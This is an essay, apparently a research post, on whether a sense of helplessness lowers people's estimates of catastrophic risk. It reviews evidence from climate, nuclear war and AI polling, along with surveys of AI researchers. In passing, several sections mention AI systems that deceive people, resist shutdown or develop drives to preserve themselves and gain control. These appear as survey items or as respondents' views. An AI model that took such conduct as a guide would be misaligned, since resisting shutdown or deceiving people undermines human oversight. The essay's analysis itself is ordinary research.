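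Party differences provide weak evidence for both a helplessness discount and fatalism. Republicans in Vlasceanu's research had less confidence in government climate action than Democrats, and Pew Research Center found that they also perceive less harm from climate change, which fits a discount. But Democrats are more pessimistic about whether countries will do enough, and they perceive more harm, which fits fatalism. The share of Democrats who expected countries to fall short rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026. In that time a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, which could have lowered Democrats' expectations of government without changing their view of the climate. Party loyalty could produce both patterns without helplessness affecting anyone's estimate.

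### When fear makes people feel more capable

The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues suggest in *Evidence for motivated control* (2015) that people who feel threatened come to believe they can do something about the threat because they want to believe it. They call this *motivated control*. The person still believes in the danger but stops believing that they are helpless, whereas in Witte's model, a frightened person who sees no remedy may deny the danger.

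Hornsey and colleagues surveyed 4,345 Australians and found that those who felt more threatened by climate change also felt more able to combat it. This remained true after they allowed for how strongly people identified as "green", which might have explained both answers. They then gave 212 Americans either a highly threatening message about climate change or one that played the threat down. Those who read the threatening message reported more collective efficacy.

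If perceiving a threat makes people more confident that it can be prevented, a survey can seem to show a helplessness discount, with lower risk estimates among those who feel helpless, even though helplessness lowered nobody's estimate. People who see a great danger will persuade themselves that somebody can prevent it, while people who see little danger have no need for that reassurance and so are more likely to feel helpless.

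Salomon and colleagues' results fit this explanation quite well. In a separate survey of 145 Americans, people who felt they had less control over climate change believed in it less, with a correlation of at least 0.40. But changing people's sense of control in the experiments did not reliably change their belief. The match is imperfect because Salomon and colleagues studied personal efficacy, while the threatening message in Hornsey's experiment raised collective efficacy.

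*Evidence for motivated control?* (Hanss, Charles and colleagues, 2025) reports a multi-country survey in which people with stronger negative emotions about climate change had a stronger sense of individual and collective efficacy and took more climate action. A German survey that asked about worry gave similar results. The link with individual efficacy was weaker for less adaptive forms of worry, so being overwhelmed may not make people feel capable. Participants in both surveys answered only once, and Hanss and colleagues say experiments and longitudinal studies are still needed.

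*Longitudinal relations between belief in climate change and environmental efficacy* (Mala, 2023) used data on 13,918 New Zealanders from 2016 and 2017 to test whether belief in climate change predicted later efficacy, or efficacy predicted later belief. Two questions measured belief and two measured efficacy, which gave four comparisons in each direction. Belief predicted later efficacy in all four, with coefficients between 0.06 and 0.08. People who were one standard deviation higher on belief in 2016 were up to 0.08 standard deviations higher on efficacy a year later than their other answers in 2016 would suggest. In the other direction, only one coefficient, 0.03, was statistically significant.

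Mala reports a statistical test in which that single path from efficacy to belief was stronger than its reverse, but this is hard to reconcile with the coefficients of 0.03 and 0.08. Either way, the effects are tiny. People's answers about efficacy also changed more from year to year than their answers about belief, and if much of that change was noise, it would have hidden some of efficacy's effect on belief. Still, the study gives little reason to think that helplessness causes disbelief.

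### What people believed about nuclear war

Nuclear war resembles an AI catastrophe more closely, because people created the danger and it could kill a large part of humanity at once. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of how people thought about nuclear war, mainly surveys of American adults. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago at one in two. By 1983, about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor.

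They nevertheless seldom worried about it, and most did nothing to prevent it, not even signing a petition. They also felt they could do little to influence the outcome. So the typical American felt helpless and still gave a high estimate. The estimate might have been higher if they had felt more powerful, but people who were denying the danger would be unlikely to put it at one in three.

Powell's master's thesis describes a 1986 study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, who used surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984. They found that what others had called "nuclear anxiety" was two attitudes with different patterns of answers. They called frequent worry about nuclear war "nuclear concern" and the expectation of annihilation "nuclear despair". A survey about worry alone would have missed some of the students who expected annihilation.

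In a 1983 study, Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared ordinary citizens with antinuclear activists and with survivalists, who prepared for a nuclear war by building shelters or storing food. The table combines their findings with Fiske's account of the general public.

| Group | Is nuclear war likely? | Can citizens help prevent it? | Would they survive it? | Do they worry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
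| General public | One in three to one in two | Mostly no | Mostly no | Seldom |
| Activists | More likely than the public thinks | Yes | No | More than the public |
| Survivalists | Fairly likely | No | Yes | Little |

Antinuclear activists felt more powerful than the public and gave higher estimates of the chance of nuclear war, which suggests that feeling helpless lowers people's estimates. But people who think a war is likely also have more reason to become activists, and Fiske notes that not every study found higher estimates among activists.

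The survivalists are a counterexample, because they thought nobody could prevent a war and still considered one fairly likely. But they had a different kind of control, since they expected their preparations to save them. Perhaps they could believe in the danger because they didn't expect to die.

Scott Hamilton and colleagues described a group they called altruistic fatalists, who thought that a nuclear war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it, and had decided to work for the good of humanity in the meantime. These people reported little anxiety. Another group, the hedonists, thought a war was very likely and took this as a reason to enjoy themselves while they could. Fiske calls this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that people can live with a high estimate of the risk without lowering it.

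In a 1986 study, Sharon Wolf, Larry Gregory and Walter Stephan applied protection motivation theory to nuclear war. According to Fiske, they found that people were more willing to take antinuclear action if they thought a war would be both likely and severe. People were also more willing if they both felt politically capable and believed that political action works. This result doesn't show how people arrive at their estimates of the risk.

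In November 1983, an American network broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack, and dozens of researchers studied its effects. People became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own chances of survival. Both viewers and non-viewers reported more hopelessness, probably because the film was so widely publicized. Yet Fiske found essentially no change in people's estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war.

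If feeling hopeless made people deny the danger, their estimates should have fallen. But the film showed what a war would be like, not whether anyone could prevent one, and people's belief that they could influence politics did not change either. The result is therefore better evidence that horror doesn't lower estimates than that helplessness doesn't lower them.

### The dispute over psychic numbing

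Many psychologists found it hard to believe that people could expect a nuclear war and not be frightened. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied survivors of Hiroshima, used the term *psychic numbing* for the way people shut off feelings they could not bear. The communication researchers Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti defended this idea in *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986). They argued that Americans knew too much about the threat to be apathetic and reported too little fear to be terrified. They concluded that people were "actively working at not caring".

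Numbing, as Sandman and Valenti describe it, mainly affects feelings. A numb person could still put the chance of nuclear war at one in three if asked, so numbing isn't the same as a helplessness discount. Sandman and Valenti also suggest that people who feel powerless try not to think about nuclear war, and that people who don't want to think about it find it convenient to feel powerless. If so, some people who say in a survey that nothing can prevent a catastrophe may be giving an excuse for ignoring it.

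Fiske thought the public's calm had a simpler explanation than suppressed fear. Most people do little about most political issues, and if they are right that they can't affect a nuclear war, they have no obvious reason to dwell on it. She compared them to a friend with cancer who believed she had a one-in-three chance of dying and could do nothing to change it, and who went on with her normal life. Some people called the friend brave, and others said she was denying reality. Fiske also warned that psychologists who were very worried about nuclear war might wrongly assume that everyone else was too, and so conclude that calm people were suppressing their fear.

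As with the reactor's neighbours and the radon householders, a questionnaire can't easily distinguish people who have suppressed their fear from people who never felt much. A few studies looked for denial in other ways, with mixed results. *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students* found no evidence of denial in three groups of students. *The possibility of nuclear war* found that more distressed people tried harder to avoid the subject. If avoidance numbed people, those who avoided the subject most should have been calmer, although distress may have led people to avoid it. In *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, however, both denial and people's sense of power over political events affected whether they intended to act.

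Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, came closer to describing a helplessness discount. They traced inaction to a feeling that individual action doesn't matter, and argued that this feeling can also stop people from distinguishing real threats from false ones. Someone who will do the same thing whether or not a warning is true has little reason to check it. This would make their estimates less accurate but not necessarily lower, because they might ignore reassuring evidence as readily as alarming evidence. Fuld and Nevin thought many people expected a nuclear war.

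After the Cold War, inattention seems to have become more common than numbing. Lytle and Karl's *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* reports two surveys of more than 1,500 Americans, which found that most did not think about the risk of nuclear weapons at all. The MacArthur Foundation's *Making Nuclear Risk a Salient Social Issue* likewise describes people who give the subject a low priority and dismiss it as not worth their effort. People can dismiss the subject in this way without thinking that nuclear war is unlikely.

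### What carries over to AI

The nuclear surveys show that people can expect a catastrophe, feel unable to prevent it and carry on as normal. Public calm about AI is therefore weak evidence that people think a catastrophe is unlikely. The obvious obstacle to halting AI development is getting rivals to agree, so fatalism about AI is probably closer to the common belief that countries won't do enough about climate change than to the rarer belief that it is too late to act.

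People who want to feel safe can doubt the danger from AI more easily than they could doubt the danger from nuclear weapons. Everyone knew the warheads existed, and Hiroshima had shown what they could do, so the main uncertainty was whether anyone would use them. With AI, people can also doubt that a system that could cause a catastrophe will ever exist, or that people would lose control of it. Helplessness might therefore lower estimates of AI risk even if it had little effect on estimates of nuclear war.

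The survivalists' way of coping is also less available for AI risk, because a shelter is no protection against human extinction. Someone who believes that a catastrophe is coming and that nobody can prevent it would have to accept this, as the altruistic fatalists did, or give up one of the two beliefs. Denial would lower their probability estimate, while motivated control would leave it high and make them more hopeful about regulation or safety research.

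## What the public believes about AI catastrophe and its power to prevent it

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

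But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably be concerned that AI could "potentially" cause it. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults, which Public First ran online from 13 to 15 September, came closer to asking how likely people thought extinction was. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. But people might differ on whether a 5% chance of extinction is moderate or enormous.

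Many people may also have had other dangers in mind when they answered questions about risk. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 49% thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% thought it would be for themselves. Extinction would kill everyone, including the respondent, so people who expected it in their lifetimes should have given similar answers to both questions. The gap suggests that many were thinking of harms they could hope to escape, such as job losses.

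In a May and June poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two.

The headline's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter could have ranked AI third. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives. Some may also have felt that nothing could be done, like the Americans who expected a nuclear war but seldom worried about it. In either case, they had not persuaded themselves that the danger wasn't real.

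### Wanting control and expecting it

Large majorities of Americans want AI kept under control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

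These answers don't measure perceived helplessness, because a person can want an off switch without believing that anyone could build one that works.

People expect much less than they hope for. About two-thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the AP-NORC poll about four in ten trusted neither political party on AI. People mostly doubt that those in charge will act, rather than that action would work.

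Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, sounded more helpless. He brought up the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He also said he didn't know where AI would end up, so feeling powerless doesn't seem to have led him to a high or low estimate of the risk.

Other people think AI is easy to control. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text and images, "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. Anyone who believes this of all AI has a reason to think a catastrophe is unlikely, and that reason is nearly the opposite of helplessness. A poll that recorded only their low estimates would not distinguish them from Tom.

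### What high concern rules out

Polls show that the American public is very worried about AI and has little faith in the companies, parties and officials who might keep it safe. This is good evidence that a lack of faith does not usually lead people to deny the danger, because if it did, most Americans would be unconcerned.

They don't rule out a helplessness discount among some people, or one that lowers estimates without removing concern. Imagine 100 people who would all put the risk from unrestricted development at 30% if they thought somebody could prevent a catastrophe. Forty of them feel helpless and halve their estimates to 15%. The group's average falls to

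0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 15% = 24%,

but all 100 could still truthfully say they were somewhat concerned. If ten of the helpless people went further and cut their estimates to nearly zero, a pollster would count them among the unconcerned, along with people who had never thought AI dangerous.

Pollsters looking for a discount would at least have to compare the estimates of people who think AI can be controlled with those of people who think it can't. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, comes closest to this comparison. It asked whether people expected "superhuman AI", meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost all mental tasks, to be developed or prevented. It also asked how likely advanced AI was to cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards. The harm question asks for a conditional estimate,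 though significant harm could fall well short of a catastrophe.

Bryson Gillette broke down the answers to both questions by how much respondents knew about what AI can already do, but didn't break down the answers to one question by the answers to the other. The figures for harm appear to be the share of each group who thought it very likely, since they average out to the half of all respondents who thought so.

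| Knowledge of AI's abilities | Superhuman AI will be prevented | Superhuman AI will be developed | Significant harm is very likely without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 77% | 67% |
| Moderate | 24% | 66% | 52% |
| Low | 31% | 54% | 30% |

The groups that were most certain superhuman AI was coming were also the most worried about harm. A strong helplessness discount would tend to produce the opposite pattern. But the knowledge test could explain much of the difference in worry. It included questions on whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and the correct answer to both was "yes, already". High scorers were therefore more likely to hold two alarming beliefs about AI. Within each group, the people who felt most helpless could still have given the lowest risk estimates.

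The answer "Prevented" was also ambiguous because it covered both government action and technical obstacles. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is impossible to build would have chosen the same answer as someone who trusts governments to ban it.

Some people who expected superhuman AI were not resigned to it. Just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and 67% thought superhuman AI would be developed. Those shares add up to about 130%, so at least three in ten respondents must have held both views.

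Party differences look more like fatalism than like people playing down a risk they feel unable to prevent. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. CBS News found that most Democrats doubt that government policy will ensure proper use of AI, while Republicans are divided. The party with less faith in the government sees more danger. But as with climate change, party loyalty could explain both answers, especially as Trump has played down fears about AI.

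### Has concern about losing control fallen?

Commentators sometimes cite a very different result, which they attribute to the Seismic Foundation, a group that studies public attitudes to AI. They say a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about a loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. If that is right, the autumn polls might reflect a brief peak in a long decline. The Quinnipiac University Poll followed a spate of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the level of concern it recorded.

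A fall over two years means little unless both surveys asked similar people the same question. Commentators quote the figure without the wording of either question, so we can't assume the two percentages are comparable. They aren't comparable with Quinnipiac's 73% either, which covers only Americans and concerns human survival.

Question wording alone can produce a gap this large. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but only 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity than about people using AI to do so. A pollster who asked the first question and then, two years later, the second could report a 40-point fall in concern even if nobody had changed their mind.

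Some decline in worry may be real. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years to around four in ten. When asked to choose, voters leaned towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control as the bigger worry. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, a press release about its survey, likewise emphasises children, relationships, jobs and mental health.

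Even a real fall would be evidence of a helplessness discount only if people had also come to feel more helpless. Growing familiarity with AI could also explain the fall, since the people who use AI most are more optimistic about it.

### The reasons people give

Pollsters can also ask people why they reject warnings about AI. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up in which Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers.

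In the new sample, 31.2% disagreed, and they could give more than one reason. Of these, 36% said that other problems, such as climate change, mattered more, 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet. AI would stay under human control according to 8.8%, and the same share mentioned its benefits. Those who said that AI would not cause extinction made up only about 7% of everyone in the survey.

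Rethink Priorities had no category for helplessness. The closest published comment came from a respondent who complained about too much "doom and gloom" and added that whatever AI becomes is inevitable. Most respondents who mentioned control felt the opposite of helpless. Many thought AI could only do what people program it to do, and one saw no reason why people couldn't just shut the computer off.

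A helplessness discount would be hard to find this way even if it were common, because people can't easily give it as a reason. "Nobody could stop it, so it probably won't happen" is plainly a bad argument, and most people who noticed themselves making it would look for a better one. Tom would say that the danger was exaggerated or far off, and the researchers would put him in the "not extinction" or "not yet" category with people who reached those views by weighing the evidence.

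The statement is also about priorities, so a fatalist who thinks extinction is very likely could disagree with it, and someone who had halved their estimate of the risk because they felt helpless could still agree. Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse the comments of people who agreed.

People may also dismiss a warning because they distrust whoever gives it. In the Politico poll, 26% thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are trying to make their products seem more powerful or important, according to The Express Tribune. About half thought the leaders were sincere.

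In *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed 13 people who worked in areas such as finance, technology and public administration. The researchers expected to find denial and used frightening scenarios to provoke it. Each participant read about a discriminatory algorithm, a leak of personal data or a blackout that AI had caused.

The researchers found what they call resigned acceptance rather than denial. Participants recognised that AI threatened jobs and privacy, but set these concerns aside because they felt they had no control or saw no alternative. "Why expend the effort?" one asked. Participants still wanted stricter regulation of AI companies, and their average agreement that it is needed rose from 8.25 to 9.42 out of 10 after they read the scenarios.

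This is some evidence that people can feel powerless about AI without denying its risks, but a convenience sample of 13 people can't show how common that is. Meier and colleagues had no control group and did not ask participants to estimate a probability. People may also find it harder to deny risks they have already seen happen, such as job losses and data leaks, than the risk of human extinction.

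### Asking for a probability before and after an argument

None of these studies changed how preventable people thought an AI catastrophe was and then measured how likely they thought it was. Two other studies asked people for a probability before and after they heard arguments about the danger, which gives some idea of how such estimates change.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment,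 rose from 50% to 70%.

That jump makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

The question included the instruction "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The answers are therefore conditional estimates, close to P(C|not A) but not identical to it, because companies could still take their own precautions. Someone who answered 70% could have a much lower overall estimate if they expected governments to step in.

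This wording suits research on helplessness, because news about whether governments will act shouldn't change a consistent person's answer. The question came from a survey of AI researchers that did not include the assumption, so answers from the two surveys aren't directly comparable.

The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys that Kestin and Soares cite. More importantly, people who cope with a frightening subject by avoiding it are unlikely to spend an evening at a talk about it, so an audience like this one leaves out many of the people in whom a helplessness discount seems most likely.

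Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. This is weak evidence against the idea that frightening arguments drive newcomers into denial. But there was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask whether people felt able to do anything about the danger.

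The other study used a less unusual group. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published in September 2024, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments and estimated again. Their first estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%.

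The nuclear surveys suggest that people can really expect a one-in-nine chance of extinction and still live normally, because Americans put the chance of nuclear war much higher than that and mostly carried on as normal. A commenter on the post had doubted that people meant these numbers, arguing that the world would look quite different if the typical person did.

In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument that AI was dangerous. After reading an argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. The decreases could therefore reflect the counterarguments rather than a defensive reaction. The main poll of 500 people left the counterarguments out, and 20% raised their estimates while 15% lowered them, with an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. When people become less worried after reading a warning, researchers should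 first check whether it also included reasons to worry less.

People also gave substantially lower initial estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider. Nathan Young, who worked on the polls, suggests that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. The Harvard survey had only one option below 5% and five above 20%, which may have pushed its answers up. Sliders also made people's second answers differ more from their first, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

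One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but the only claim in it was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was less effective than most of the others at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling, and overall they responded to it much as they did to the real arguments. Researchers who told people that nobody could stop AI, and then saw their estimates fall by a point or two, would need a similar dummy message to tell whether helplessness was the cause.

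## Helplessness and control in AI researchers' estimates

AI researchers have more reason than most people to ask whether anyone can control advanced AI, and several surveys have asked them how likely a catastrophe is. The results suggest that low concern tends to go with confidence that people will stay in control. If a helplessness discount were common among researchers, many of those who doubt that anyone can make AI safe would also give low estimates.

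*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated how strongly they agreed with nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters. Experts who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, and that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The opposite view, AI as an uncontrollable agent, is that advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control. Experts who held this view were more likely to think that AI researchers should worry about catastrophe.

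Field also asked how well the experts knew terms from safety research, such as *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people). Of those less familiar with that term, 41% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew it well.

People who trust the off switch can give a low estimate without feeling helpless, as can members of the public who believe AI can only do what people tell it to. The experts who doubted the off switch tended not to call the risks overstated, although they should have been the ones to do so if helplessness were the main source of low estimates.

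The 15% is only about four people, though, because just 23% of the sample, or about 26 people, knew the term well. Safety researchers would mostly know the term, and almost all of them rejected the statement about the off switch. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers who all disagreed, then four of the other 16 agreed, or 25%. With so few people, the gap between 25% and 41% could easily be due to chance.

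Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read that literature, so their concern may have come first. Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the passages clearly changed participants' views, but with only about 22 people per passage, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

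Doubting that a rogue AI could be shut down is also different from feeling helpless. An expert may have this doubt and still trust researchers to prevent AI from going rogue, or governments to stop companies from building it. Experts who have lost hope in all of these safeguards could give lower estimates of catastrophic risk than other experts who doubt that shutdown would work. Field's data wouldn't show this because the survey measured agreement with statements, not probabilities.

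### Surveys that asked for a probability

The organisation AI Impacts has run much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In both years, as in 2016, the median researcher put the chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction, at 5%. AI has changed a great deal since 2023, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

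In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly varied the wording of a question about AI risk. Some researchers estimated the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median answer was 10%. The second estimate should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome.

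Thinking about uncontrollable AI might make researchers raise their estimates, but the medians exaggerate the difference between the two questions. The share who answered 10% or more was 47% for the first question and 51% for the second. People favour round numbers, so once that share passed half, the median jumped from 5% to 10%. A gap of four percentage points could be chance, even in a survey of this size. The second question also didn't state that nobody could prevent a loss of control.

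The same survey could provide a better test. Grace and colleagues asked some participants about a problem Russell had described, that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. In 2023, 57% thought this problem was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. All participants were also supposed to estimate the chance of an extremely bad outcome, and the anonymised answers are public, so anyone could check whether those who thought the problem hardest gave lower estimates. If they are consistent, they should, if anything, give higher estimates, because AI is more dangerous if its makers can't get it to do what they want. Clearly lower estimates would be a reason to suspect a discount.

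### Dietterich's objection

Some researchers think the questions encouraged high estimates. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He said many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required participants to assume that someone would eventually build "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task. Dietterich noted that not every researcher assumes this.

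Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone will ever build such machines, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. She would answer 10%, but her overall estimate would be only 2% if she sees no other way for AI to cause a catastrophe. Her answer is conditional on the machines being built, so it excludes the possible remedy of never building them. It can still account for restrictions on development, since governments might let companies build the machines only with strict safeguards.

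Dietterich's objection applies less to the questions about extinction or disempowerment, which did not include this assumption. Their medians were also 5% or 10%, so the assumption probably didn't produce the headline result. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it, complained instead that the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. This is also a problem for research on helplessness, because participants with no particular catastrophe in mind can't easily judge whether anyone could prevent it.

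Critics have also suggested that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. Researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. So the survey probably included many people who avoid the subject, unlike the audience at the Harvard talk.

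Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median estimate, 9%. Avoiding the subject may have kept the others' estimates low, or people who think the risk is high may spend more time thinking about it.

A newer survey asked about a somewhat different catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Some participants doubted that a disaster would become so deadly. Like the experts who trust the off switch, they expected people to act on the risk, in this case by taking protective measures after earlier warning events.

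### The case for a discount

The researcher Andrew Critch drafted a list of biases that might make AI developers underestimate the danger and published it years later as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. He starts with the *illusion of control*, the tendency to overestimate one's chance of success. He also lists the optimistic bias, a growing fondness for the familiar, persistence with failing projects, and insensitivity to scale. He thinks the last of these could make people either overestimate or underestimate the risk.

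Critch's list of biases does not include helplessness. He expects low estimates because several of the biases would make developers too confident in their systems, which is nearly the opposite of feeling helpless. A developer who lost the illusion of control would feel more helpless and should give a higher estimate.

Bengio comes closer to describing avoidance. Before 2023, he read a draft of a book by Russell about the danger of losing control of AI. He understood the argument intellectually but had not "fully digested" what it meant for him emotionally, and he still felt good about his work. ChatGPT changed his mind, and he told Time that it was "very challenging psychologically" to realise that his life's work might be catastrophic.

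In spring 2023, he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. A helplessness discount should have made this conclusion reassuring, but he became more worried. He had also just begun to expect human-level AI sooner, which could explain his worry. He writes that on some days he wishes he could brush the thoughts away, so he was tempted to deny the danger but still believed in it.

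Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author with Nate Soares of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has described another way researchers might come to underestimate the danger. In an April 2022 essay known as "Death with Dignity", he warned against reasoning that, since everyone will die anyway if a doubtful plan fails, one may as well assume it will work.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that AI safety is too hard for anyone to solve, in which case catastrophe is 90% likely. If it is easier than that, she thinks catastrophe is 10% likely. Her work can only help if the problem is solvable, so it makes sense for her to plan for that case. But her overall estimate should be

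0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

If a researcher has planned for the hopeful case for so long that she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% on a survey, she has left out the possibility that the problem is hopeless. That would be a helplessness discount, and she could acquire it through habit, without being frightened.

### The case for despair

Yudkowsky's essay is better known for its pessimism. He argued that humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI and that people should try to improve its slim chances, which he called dying with more dignity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as over 95%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is at the other extreme, with an estimate of under 0.01%.

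Yudkowsky's belief in the danger came before his despair about preventing it, since he had worked on AI risk for about two decades before he wrote the essay. Despair could still have raised his estimate, because low mood can make bad events seem more likely. But losing hope in the remedies should have raised his overall estimate even if he was unbiased. Only a rise in his estimate of the risk from unrestricted development would suggest that despair had distorted his judgment.

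People with high estimates also do not always give up. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Many of them were presumably worried, but they seem to have thought someone could still act.

### The statements of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were racing to build AI that could improve itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the risks, he said, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

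According to Coxon, some staff at Anthropic feel helpless to stop the race but are confident that their own company has the best chance of building advanced AI safely. Critch warned that developers might be too optimistic in this way about their own systems compared with other people's. Someone with this attitude might give a low estimate of the risk from their own company's AI and a high one for a rival's, so it would be hard to tell from their overall estimate how much control they think they have.

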